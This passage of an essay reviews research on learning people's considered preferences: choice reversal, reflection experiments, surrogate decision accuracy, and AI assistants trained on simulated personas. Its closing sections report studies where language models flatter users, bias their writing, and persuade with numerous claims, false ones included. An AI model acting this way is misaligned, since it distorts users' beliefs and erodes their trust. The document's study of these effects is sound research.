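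Choice blindness raises a different worry about an assistant that keeps the records. Suppose it tells Ana, wrongly, that she chose the cello last Tuesday and seemed to enjoy it. She might accept this, give a reason for the choice and be more inclined to play next week. The assistant could unintentionally create evidence for its own theory of what she wants, so it should show her what it recorded and keep its interpretation separate.

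### Being sure without having thought about it

The experiments support using low confidence as a sign that someone may reverse a choice. It is much less clear that high confidence means a preference has been carefully considered, because a person who has never questioned a preference may be just as sure of it as one who has examined it for years.

*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* provides some evidence that confidence can keep a judgement stable whether or not the confidence is justified. The researchers changed the display in a moving-dots task so that 28 participants felt slightly more confident without becoming more accurate. Participants whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (correlation −0.69). The task had right answers, so the researchers could tell that the extra confidence was unjustified. An assistant has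 no such check on Ana's tastes, and it could make her more confident just by praising her choices. She would then reverse fewer of them, and its record of her preferences would look more accurate.

Folke and colleagues found that confident choices violate transitivity less often, which is the best evidence that confidence reflects more than stability. Armand's doctoral thesis on metacognition likewise describes people as monitoring whether their decisions cohere with their preferences. But a person's choices can cohere even if they have never considered a rival view, as in a narrow equilibrium. When Ana believed her childhood teacher, she would probably have felt confident about all her judgements.

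Confidence in a choice also doesn't reveal a second-order preference against it, such as the one Frankfurt's unwilling addict has.

The questions an assistant should ask therefore depend on what it has to decide. To judge whether Ana will want to cancel Thursday's lesson, it can ask how sure she is. To find out whether she would still refuse lessons after careful thought, it has to ask what she has tried and what she believes about adult beginners. If she says she is certain that lessons would be wasted on her, the assistant can expect her to say the same next month, whether or not she has ever checked.

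## Experiments in which people reconsider their choices

Several groups of researchers have recorded people's choices, pointed out where two choices conflict or where one conflicts with a principle the person accepts, and let the person revise whichever they like. This is a small-scale search for reflective equilibrium. The experiments usually use gambles instead of moral cases because conflicts between choices about gambles are easy to spot.

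In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two choices to make, and Savage later reconsidered his answers. In a common version of the problem, each option is a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
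| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so under Savage's own "sure-thing principle" they should not affect the decision. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so anyone who takes the safe option in the first should also take it in the second. Savage took the safe option first and the risky one second, as many people have since. After thinking it over, he changed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there had been no error, because being certain of a fortune is worth something in itself.

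### Reading the arguments

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make some choices, read arguments for and against the principles involved, and discuss them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the principles either from the start or by the end of the discussion. But *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that later researchers worried MacCrimmon might have unintentionally persuaded the executives to change their choices.

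In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of discussion. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes, then showed each person an argument for the position their choices had gone against. When people chose again, the most common response was still to break the principle. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both positions before choosing. These participants found the argument against the principle more convincing, yet most of them obeyed the principle in Allais's problem. A helper therefore can't assume that people will choose in line with the argument they find more convincing.

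Economists later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real prizes. Each person read only the argument that opposed their initial choices. About 41% broke the principle before reading, and about the same share broke it afterwards, but many people switched. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his.

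Ana's assistant would be running the same experiment if it gave her only the best case for whichever activity she had been neglecting. She might well change her mind, but that wouldn't show that she would have reached the same conclusion after hearing both sides.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Slovic and Tversky's participants had never said that they accepted the principle. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts experiments like Slovic and Tversky's, which confront people directly, with a newer design in which people first say which rules they want to follow. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) introduced this design in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

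The participants read six standard rules of rational choice and, for each one, chose whether to have it determine a decision for them or to make the decision themselves. Their selections could affect their pay, so they had a reason to select only rules they agreed with. They also read the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". About 85% selected the standard rules and only about 10% selected the opposites, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them.

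Agreeing with a rule did not help people follow it. People who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So if Ana sincerely says that weeknights are for getting better at something, her assistant may learn very little about how she will spend Tuesday night.

One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's examples shows how a revision works:

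1. A participant selects the rule that if she picks an option from a set of three, she should also pick it when only one of the others is available.
2. She later chooses between a 20% chance of $10 (black), a 40% chance of $6 (grey) and a 20% chance of $7 (white). She picks black.
3. On another screen, she chooses between black and grey only. This time she picks grey.
4. The program shows her the rule beside both choices, and explains that the rule would have picked black on the second screen.
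5. She can drop the rule, change either choice, do both, or leave everything as it is. Any answer on the screen may determine what she earns.

White is clearly worse than black because it offers the same chance of a smaller prize. Including white probably makes black look better by comparison, which marketers call a decoy effect. Without white, she may notice that grey pays more on average ($2.40) than black ($2).

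She can satisfy the rule by changing the second choice to black or the first to grey. So she can learn from the rule that her choices are inconsistent, but not which gamble she prefers. The explanation on the screen might also nudge her towards black, because it takes the first choice as given and applies the rule to the second.

Suppose Ana prefers an hour-long cello lesson to television when the assistant also lists a half-hour lesson at the same price, but prefers television when the half-hour lesson isn't listed. If the assistant says, "You picked the lesson last time, so shall I book it?", she may agree just to be consistent. If it had reminded her that she once picked television, she might have watched television for the same reason.

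In 468 cases, participants broke rules they had selected. The table shows what they did when they saw the conflict. In the remaining cases, they changed something else or were still inconsistent after making changes.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed their choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
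| Ignore options you wouldn't pick | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Ignore a part that both gambles share, whatever it is | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Keep your preference when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Prefer a gamble with better chances at every level of prize | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
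| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| The opposites of the rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people regarded as mistakes. The figure depends on which rules they tested most, since two-fifths of the conflicts involved the last of the six rules. It would be 57% if each rule counted equally. People gave up particular choices far more often than they gave up principles, although reflective equilibrium allows either. They may have trusted the principles more, or cared little about gambles for a few dollars. Someone who loved television might be more willing to give up a principle about self-improvement.

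People corrected their choices to fit the rule about better chances least often, even though it was the most popular of the six. They may have had trouble seeing how it applied, since the three rules they were least likely to act on all involve mixing gambles or comparing several probabilities at once. Tiredness may also explain some of the conflicts they left unresolved. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where choosing for oneself cost $1 and people faced more conflicts, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

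A follow-up with 500 people online, which tested only the rule about mixing gambles and its opposite, gives more reason for caution. People changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 31% of conflicts, and the rate was the same for its deliberately unappealing opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention and answered more randomly. If so, a person may revise a choice to fit a rule without having thought about the rule.

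The follow-up also measured how reflective people were, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the sensible rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. The better scorers may have seen a reason to break the rule, or the others may have been more willing to defer to it.

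### The same people a few weeks later

Unlike the experiments above, a study of imaginary retirement investments by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball checked whether people's revisions lasted. They tested 596 students at Cornell University, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later.

In one version, the students compared two plans. Under both, there was an even chance that their investments would do badly or well by the age of 50. If the investments did badly, both plans gave them an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 a year in retirement. If they did well, the safer plan paid $150,000, while the riskier one gave an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. One screen showed these two stages as a branching diagram. Another showed only the overall chances:

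| | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | – | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Riskier plan | 25% | – | 50% | 25% |

The returning students saw pairs of screens that described the same plans, and 26% of their first answers to these pairs were inconsistent. When this happened, the program showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently on the two screens. The student could change either answer to match the other, leave both alone, or reverse both.

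The program also asked about some pairs of answers that already matched. Students revised these only 1.9% of the time, but they brought conflicting answers into line 46% of the time, so they weren't changing their answers merely because the program asked about them. This doesn't rule out subtler pressure, because the question asked whether the choices "should" be the same, and people who have just learned that they contradicted themselves may want to look sensible. Very few students said they had answered to please the experimenters, but people don't always know why they do things.

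Among the returning students, conflicts between screens fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. When the program offered to let students rank the options involved in their circular choices, they sometimes declined, nearly half the time because they said they didn't know which they preferred. If a helper had insisted that those students rank the options, the ranking would not have shown what they wanted.

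One kind of conflict did not become less common, occurring in about 14% of possible cases at both the start and the end. Students sometimes made a different decision about their investments at 50 if the plan also showed them turning down a safe investment at 35. Some may have thought the investment they had given up was relevant to the later decision. Similarly, if Ana has missed a friend's dinner to practise, she may want to work on the Bach instead of scales, even though the dinner is over and the scales are as useful as ever.

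The students' reasons for revising bear on whether reflection discovers preferences or constructs them. In 46% of revisions, they said their first choice had been a mistake. In another 38%, they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as support for the principles, and suggest that the second group had come to understand their preferences better. But people could give the same answer if the questions had created a new preference.

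If reflection had uncovered lasting preferences, students' final choices should have agreed across the two sessions more often than their first choices did. Final choices agreed 72.2% of the time, only slightly more often than first choices, which agreed 68.1% of the time. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, agreement rose from 72.5% for first choices to 77.7% for final choices. Even after reconsidering everything twice, these students still chose differently a few weeks later more than a fifth of the time.

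Reflection therefore improved people's consistency much more within a session than between sessions. Some of the improvement lasted, because students started the second session with fewer conflicts than they had at the start of the first, even when the sums of money were different. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the students had learned to be more careful. If they are right, part of the lasting improvement came from a habit of checking for contradictions, and a helper may not learn much from that habit about what someone wants.

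The researchers also estimated that the random variation in students' choices fell by about 70%, while their average attitude to risk did not detectably change. This supports noisy optimality, which treats such variation as random slips. But the estimate assumed that each student had a stable attitude to risk in each session and that any departure from it was an error. The choices were also hypothetical, and two to four weeks is a short time to test a preference about retirement.

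### Other ways of thinking again

Showing people a specific contradiction seems to make their choices more consistent than just letting them choose again. Benjamin and colleagues review several experiments in which people faced the same gambles repeatedly. Their choices usually became more consistent with standard theory, but many conflicts remained. In one experiment, by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, people made 25 choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their average consistency score rose from 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. In some of the experiments, choices improved only if people saw how the gambles turned out.

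Another approach is to have people write down reasons before they choose. In one experiment, this removed the effect of describing a risky choice in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. In three later experiments, writing reasons reduced such effects but did not remove them. Explaining one's reasoning also helps with ordinary classroom mathematics, but it can make people worse at problems solved through sudden insight and at decisions that depend on feelings.

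The best-known demonstration of this is Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's 1991 experiment with strawberry jam. Students who tasted and rated five jams agreed fairly well with a panel of expert tasters (a correlation of 0.55). Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11). Wilson and Schooler thought that these students had focused on features that were easy to put into words and had adjusted their opinions to fit. However, agreement with experts is an odd test of personal taste, because a student can like a jam less favoured by the panel without being wrong.

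In a better test in 1993, Wilson and other colleagues had students choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to write first about why they liked or disliked each one. Those who wrote about their reasons were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a print of a painting, and a few weeks later they reported being less satisfied with their choice. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure too, because people can adapt to almost anything, but these students had at least lived with their posters before they reported it.

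If the assistant asks Ana to list reasons for and against the cello, she will easily think of the cost of lessons, the noise and the merits of having a hobby. She may find it much harder to describe what it was like to get a phrase right. The list could then lead her to give up the cello, or to take it up because it sounds admirable, and she would regret either choice if her reasons had little to do with how she felt when she played. This supports Franklin and colleagues' point that careful reasoning isn't a neutral way to find out what someone wants. It is also a reason to ask her how each evening went without asking her to explain why.

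People can also reflect seriously and still miss what is influencing them. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers to judge moral dilemmas, including cases in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as they affected other academics' judgements. The effects were no smaller among participants who had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions and descriptions of the case, or among those with expertise in the issues the dilemmas raised.

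These were moral judgements, and people might respond differently when they consider how to spend their evenings. The philosophers also had to imagine the other version of the choice, without knowing how they would have answered it, whereas the Cornell students saw both versions side by side with their own conflicting answers. To protect Ana from the effects of its wording, an assistant should therefore show her both wordings, because advice to think carefully may have no effect.

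### Reflection led by a language model

A helper could also lead someone through reflection and learn their preferences from the conversation. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The 21 participants, all from the University of Waterloo, watched simulated farmers collect apples and litter on a small grid where each farmer owned one orchard. The participants had to decide whether one farmer was behaving "respectfully".

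Each participant judged four examples and explained their verdicts. After the first few, the language model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider, and the person replied. Participants could then revise their earlier judgements, and seven of the 21 did. The model next asked about the example whose verdict was hardest for it to predict. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone judged 50 more scenes, and the researchers tested how well the model could predict some of those verdicts from the conversation.

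The researchers compared the system with a version that learned from examples and explanations but without the exchange about features. They also trained a small neural network on 30 of each person's verdicts. A second study did the same for nine people who decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

| Method | Accuracy for respectful farming (21 people) | Accuracy for driving dilemmas (9 people) |
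|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network with 30 of the person's verdicts | 59% | 79% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points in the first study, with a plausible range of 5 to 13. It added 12 in the second, but with only nine people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 27. The method used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. When the network had 30 verdicts, it did better than reflection on the driving dilemmas but worse on the farming ones. People agreed with each other more about driving, and they may have followed simpler rules there.

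Participants meant different things by "respectful". One cared only about whether the farmer stayed in his own orchard, while three others each relied on seven features. A helper that started with the average person's idea of respect would have served many of them badly. A network trained on everyone's verdicts together did no better than chance.

It is much less clear whether the conversation uncovered these definitions or helped to produce them. In interviews, many participants said their idea of respect had developed during the session. At least five reconsidered it because of features the language model suggested, though others kept their original view. Blair and colleagues regard these changes as a benefit of reflection, and assume that people often construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations.

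Suppose the model asks a participant whether it matters that the farmer picks up litter before apples. She hadn't thought about litter, but she decides that it matters and judges the 50 scenes accordingly. The model has a record of her answer, so it predicts her verdicts well. It would have done equally well if she had cared about litter all along and only needed a reminder to mention it. Because the researchers collected the verdicts after the conversation, their accuracy scores can't distinguish the two cases. The version without reflection may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, since it had to predict verdicts that the conversation could have changed.

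Researchers could find out more by collecting some verdicts before the conversation and randomly varying which features the model suggests to each person. If people tended to adopt whichever features the model mentioned, the conversation would be producing their definitions. If they accepted some suggestions and rejected others regardless of what the model emphasised, it would more probably be uncovering something they already cared about. Testing them again after a month would show whether the definitions lasted.

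Ana's assistant can easily take a similar precaution. Before it suggests she might be happier practising in the mornings, or that she seems to like an audience, it can ask her to write down what she enjoyed and disliked about the past week's evenings. If she then says she has always loved playing for other people, they can both look back at what she wrote before the suggestion.

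## Studies of real helpers: relatives, doctors and AI systems

When a patient can no longer make decisions about treatment, doctors usually ask a close relative what the patient would have chosen. Under this standard, known as substituted judgement, the relative should set their own wishes aside. To test how well relatives do this, researchers ask patients what they would want in an imaginary situation and separately ask the relatives to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the relative predicts that answer.

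*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. The predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin who had the role by default. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found accuracy ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

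Doctors seem to be worse than relatives at predicting what patients want. Shalowitz and his co-authors report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that several studies found this. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from poor record-keeping rather than doctors imposing their own values.

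### Accuracy without insight

A relative can score well by giving the answer that most people would give. In a study of imaginary strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The relatives were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always answering yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

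Relatives next predicted whether the patient would want a procedure to remove the clot. They were right 87% of the time, but they identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted it. The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, although relatives were right 76.5% of the time on average.

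Accuracy figures therefore need to be compared with what a stranger could guess. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over about their partners' wishes. On three treatment questions, such as whether the partner would want resuscitation, people got an average of 1.9 right. The majority answers to those questions were favoured by 94.6%, 63.3% and 59.1% of the sample, so a stranger who always guessed the majority answer would get about 2.2 right on average.

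That comparison is a little unfair to the partners, because they could answer "don't know", which scored nothing, while the stranger knows the survey results. Still, decades together don't seem to have given the partners a large advantage.

### Guessing from one's own wishes

Relatives may also predict that a patient wants what they would want themselves. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) cites work by Angela Fagerlin and others in which relatives' own preferences explained more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' actual preferences did. The paper also found this tendency in its own sample of 2,750 married couples in their mid-sixties. Nearly all were white, and at least one partner in each couple had finished high school in Wisconsin.

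Each person imagined having a serious illness with very little chance of survival. They said whether they would continue all treatment or stop it if they were in constant severe pain, and if cognitive impairment left them barely able to speak, walk or recognise anyone. They also predicted their spouse's answers. Their predictions were wrong 26% of the time for pain and 13% of the time for cognitive impairment, and in both cases leaned towards their own preferences.

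One possible reason is that people assume they resemble those they are close to. Another is that people who are not in pain find it hard to imagine being in pain, so they may misjudge what they would want for themselves and then make the same mistake about their spouse.

But using one's own preference as a prior isn't always a mistake, because couples often want similar things. Suppose people in general are evenly divided about a treatment and spouses agree 70% of the time. A husband who knows nothing about his wife's wishes will be right 70% of the time if he assumes she agrees with him, but only 50% of the time if he guesses from the general population.

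The same assumption works less well when most people agree. Suppose 90% of people would refuse a treatment and spouses are only slightly more alike than strangers. A thousand couples might divide as follows.

| | Husband would refuse | Husband would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Wife would refuse | 830 | 70 |
| Wife would accept | 70 | 30 |

If every husband assumes that his wife agrees with him, 860 will be right. If they all guess that she would refuse, 900 will be right. The 100 husbands who would accept the treatment themselves have the most reason to be careful, because 70 of them have wives who would refuse it. However, the 100 wives who would accept it do better if each husband assumes that his wife agrees with him. Thirty of them then get what they want, while none do if every husband guesses that his wife would refuse.

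Moorman and colleagues found that, when judging what their spouse wanted, people who had discussed the subject with them relied on their own wishes about as much as people who hadn't. So did people whose spouse had legally appointed them to decide. This suggests that the tendency is at least partly a failure to update on what the spouse has said. However, the couples who talked were not randomly selected, and some of their talks may have been very short.

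Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at relatives' wrong predictions of what seriously ill hospital patients wanted. In 144 patient-relative pairs, the relative was wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, and 62.5% of these predictions matched what the relative wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the relative was wrong about whether the patient wanted to extend life or relieve pain, and 88.4% of these predictions matched what the relative wanted.

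These wishes differ from the ones in the Wisconsin study. A daughter might refuse a ventilator for herself and still want one for her father because she can't bear to lose him. Marks and Arkes left out correct predictions, so they also left out every case in which the relative's wishes led to the right answer. Their percentages show where errors come from, but not whether relatives would be more accurate if they ignored their own wishes.

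A friend who planned Ana's evenings could make either mistake. If he finds music lessons tedious, he may assume that she does too. If he would enjoy having a cellist for a friend, he may decide that she longs to play. His taste is some evidence about hers if they have liked the same things for years, but it should count for very little after she has told him how last night's practice went.

### Confidence and conversation

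More than 80% of the Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who thought so were more accurate, but respondents were generally overconfident. They were asked to rate how important 11 features of the last months of life, such as choosing where to die or staying mentally alert, were to their partner. On the four-point scale their partner had used, they were exactly right about an average of 5.1 features. When they only had to say whether each feature was important to their partner, they were right about an average of 8.6.

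Evidence is mixed on whether couples predict each other's wishes more accurately after talking about them. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's review found that earlier discussion did not improve predictions, and Moorman and her co-authors cite an experiment in which a planned discussion made no difference either. But the dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and another of 60 pairs in which relatives did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher. Conversations led by someone else may work better because a couple on their own can easily stop once each thinks the other agrees.

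In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, relatives drew on past conversations and felt more confident that they were making the right decision. If those conversations did not also make them more accurate, the extra confidence could do harm. It may comfort a grieving husband, but it also gives him less reason to look for signs that he is wrong.

### The answer that counts as right

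All these studies judge a relative's accuracy by what the patient said, usually about a situation the patient had never been in. None tests a considered preference in the full sense. The Wisconsin participants answered two questions by telephone, each with two options. The researchers counted "I don't know" as missing data, which removed between 3.6% and 6.8% of people's answers about themselves. The people who gave that answer may have been the most like Ana, and the study doesn't show how well anyone would have decided for them.

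Patients' wishes may also change when their health changes, as death approaches, and even during long periods of stable health. Healthy people often say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became severely disabled, because they can't picture themselves coping, but many people do adapt to disability. A relative who accurately reports what a patient said at 65 may therefore be reporting a wish the patient formed without knowing what life would be like at 75.

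Patients' changes of mind limit how accurately any predictor can judge their future answers. Suppose 80% of patients would give the same yes-or-no answer next year as today. Relatives who are right about 68% of today's answers would be right about only 61% of next year's, if their errors are unrelated to the patients' changes of mind. Even relatives who made no errors about today's answers would be right about only 80% of next year's.

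Some patients don't want an accurate prediction of their choices. Moorman and her co-authors note that some people appoint a relative to carry out their wishes strictly, while others do so because they would rather not decide. For the second group, the preference that matters most is about who chooses, and a relative could respect it fully while picking a treatment the patient would not have picked.

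A relative who knows the patient's wishes may also decide against them. In a national survey described by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, people read about older hospital patients who had recorded their wishes. Respondents were more likely to say that the relative should choose comfort care when the patient had dementia, and they favoured life-extending treatment when the patient did not. They answered this way even if the patient had asked for the other option. Better prediction would not have changed their answers, because they already knew what the patient wanted and were applying their own view of which lives were worth prolonging.

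### Predicting from similar patients

Since relatives are often wrong about a patient's wishes, Shalowitz and his co-authors asked whether doctors could predict those wishes from surveys. Most Americans in the surveys they found thought that permanently losing the ability to reason, remember and communicate was as bad as death or worse. Many wanted life-saving treatment if it gave them even a 1% chance of avoiding that loss. So the researchers proposed a simple rule that predicts a patient wants treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of keeping or regaining those abilities.

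The researchers tested the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. Although it used no information about the patient as a person, it was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Relatives did better here than in the review as a whole, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many scenarios described the patient's chances only in words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide how to interpret those words when applying the rule.

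Shalowitz and colleagues expect a better version to take account of a patient's characteristics. They imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, a doctor who knew nothing else about his wishes could reasonably predict that he would refuse too.

The most serious objection is that this man may be one of the other 10%. The predictor would keep making wrong predictions for people who differ from their group. Critics add that a prediction drawn from other people has nothing to do with the patient's own reasons, so it would not respect his choices even if it were right.

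A fair reply to the first part is that doctors would use the predictor only when they had no clear evidence of the patient's wishes, and that a relative who guesses from his own preferences is also using a prior, based on one person. We also can't assume that relatives protect unusual patients, since in the two stroke questions above they identified only three of the 24 patients who disagreed with the majority.

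Brian Earp and colleagues responded to the second part in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model trained on patient-specific material, such as past treatment decisions or the patient's writing, so that its predictions reflect that person's values and reasons. This seems a real improvement for patients who have left a long record and whose values have stayed much the same. It would help less with someone who is changing. If a model were trained on everything Ana wrote before this spring, it would have plenty of data on her taste in drama series but none on how she feels when she plays.

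A good test would compare such a model with relatives, the simple rule and the patient's own answer a year earlier. It should measure how well each predicts what patients say after learning about the condition and talking to people who live with it. Otherwise, the model could become very good at predicting patients' first impressions.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, although some worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's wishes. A common view was that the relative should determine how to make the decision, whatever the patient would have preferred. If relatives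 kept the final say, a predictor would therefore not stop them from imposing their own assumptions, but it might make them notice when they did.

### An assistant trained on invented people

Franklin and colleagues describe collaborative filtering, a common method in recommender systems that assumes a user will like what others with similar behaviour or backgrounds like. A new assistant has no such users to learn from, and early mistakes may lead people to switch it off. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by having the assistant learn from invented users.

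The researchers took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on US census statistics. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, wrote a week of activities for each one, then played that person reacting to an assistant's suggestions. Its responses covered whether each suggestion was welcome, why, and what the assistant should have done. The researchers used the resulting 100,000 or so examples to train a small model that can run on a phone. The assistant therefore starts with assumptions, learned from simulated people, about when to interrupt, how much to do without asking, and how to talk.

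After that, the assistant adapts to its owner. When the owner rejects or ignores a suggestion, or gives it a low rating, the assistant shifts its later behaviour away from what it did. If it stops getting a particular kind of feedback, the shift fades and the assistant moves back towards the average invented person.

This design could go wrong with Ana in two ways. If she ignores a suggestion to practise because she is in the bath, the assistant counts this as a rejection, although Xuan and his co-authors acknowledge that silence can mean many other things. And if she tells it in October that she likes to practise before dinner, that preference slowly loses influence unless she repeats it, which people in the invented population never have to do.

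The invented people's mix of activities also differs from that of real people. Work made up 24% of their activities and entertainment 10%, compared with 6.5% and 17.4% for Americans of similar age, education and other characteristics in a national time-use survey. The assistant would therefore have had less practice with evenings like Ana's than with work.

In simulations, the assistant correctly judged whether to speak 14% of the time before training and 82% after. But GPT-4.1 played the owner in those tests and had also produced the training examples. The assistant had apparently learned a good deal about how GPT-4.1 simulates people, since it scored 0.88 out of 1 on timing when GPT-4.1 played the owner, but 0.55 with a Claude model and 0.40 with a Llama model.

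Thirty-four real people then took part. In the first study, each saw ten short illustrated stories of everyday situations and chose between a reply from the personalised assistant and one from an assistant without personalisation. They picked the personalised reply 62% of the time, a figure Xuan and colleagues treat as descriptive. But the assistant had personalised its replies for an invented person the participants knew nothing about. The result therefore suggests that the replies suited the situation, but doesn't show whether the assistant could work out what a particular person wanted.

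In the second study, the same people went through ten more stories in three groups of about eleven. One group had an assistant that adapted to feedback, one had an assistant that didn't, and one had a mixture. Those with the adaptive assistant reported more trust, comfort and satisfaction, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Participants answered the questionnaire right after the session, and nobody checked whether they still felt the same a month later.

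Neither study measured considered preferences. People rated whether an interruption seemed timely or polite. These ratings are useful, but someone can be very satisfied with an assistant that never raises the question of the cello. Xuan and co-authors also point out that many people have not yet worked out how they want a proactive assistant to behave, so data from real users may reflect their early experiments rather than stable preferences. This problem applies to most research of this kind.

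### Assistants that agree

The assistants described so far could misread a person, but one that talks can also change what the person thinks, and agreeing with them may be the easiest way to do it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, across the 11 they tested. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got the agreeable version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

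The participants were judging quarrels, and the researchers questioned them soon after the exchange, so the study doesn't show that agreement fixes a preference for months. But it does show how that could begin. If Ana mentions that lessons would probably be wasted on her, an agreeable assistant will say that it is wise to know one's limits. She becomes surer of a belief she has never tested and likes the assistant better for confirming it, so the developer wouldn't see the problem in her satisfaction ratings.

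An assistant can also pull people towards a particular view. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested the next few words, favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards, although the assistant never argued with them.

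### Assistants that argue

Newer systems are much better at open persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

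In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than the unrelated chat did. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3. The debaters' figure rose to 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points.

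The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were poor at noticing the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

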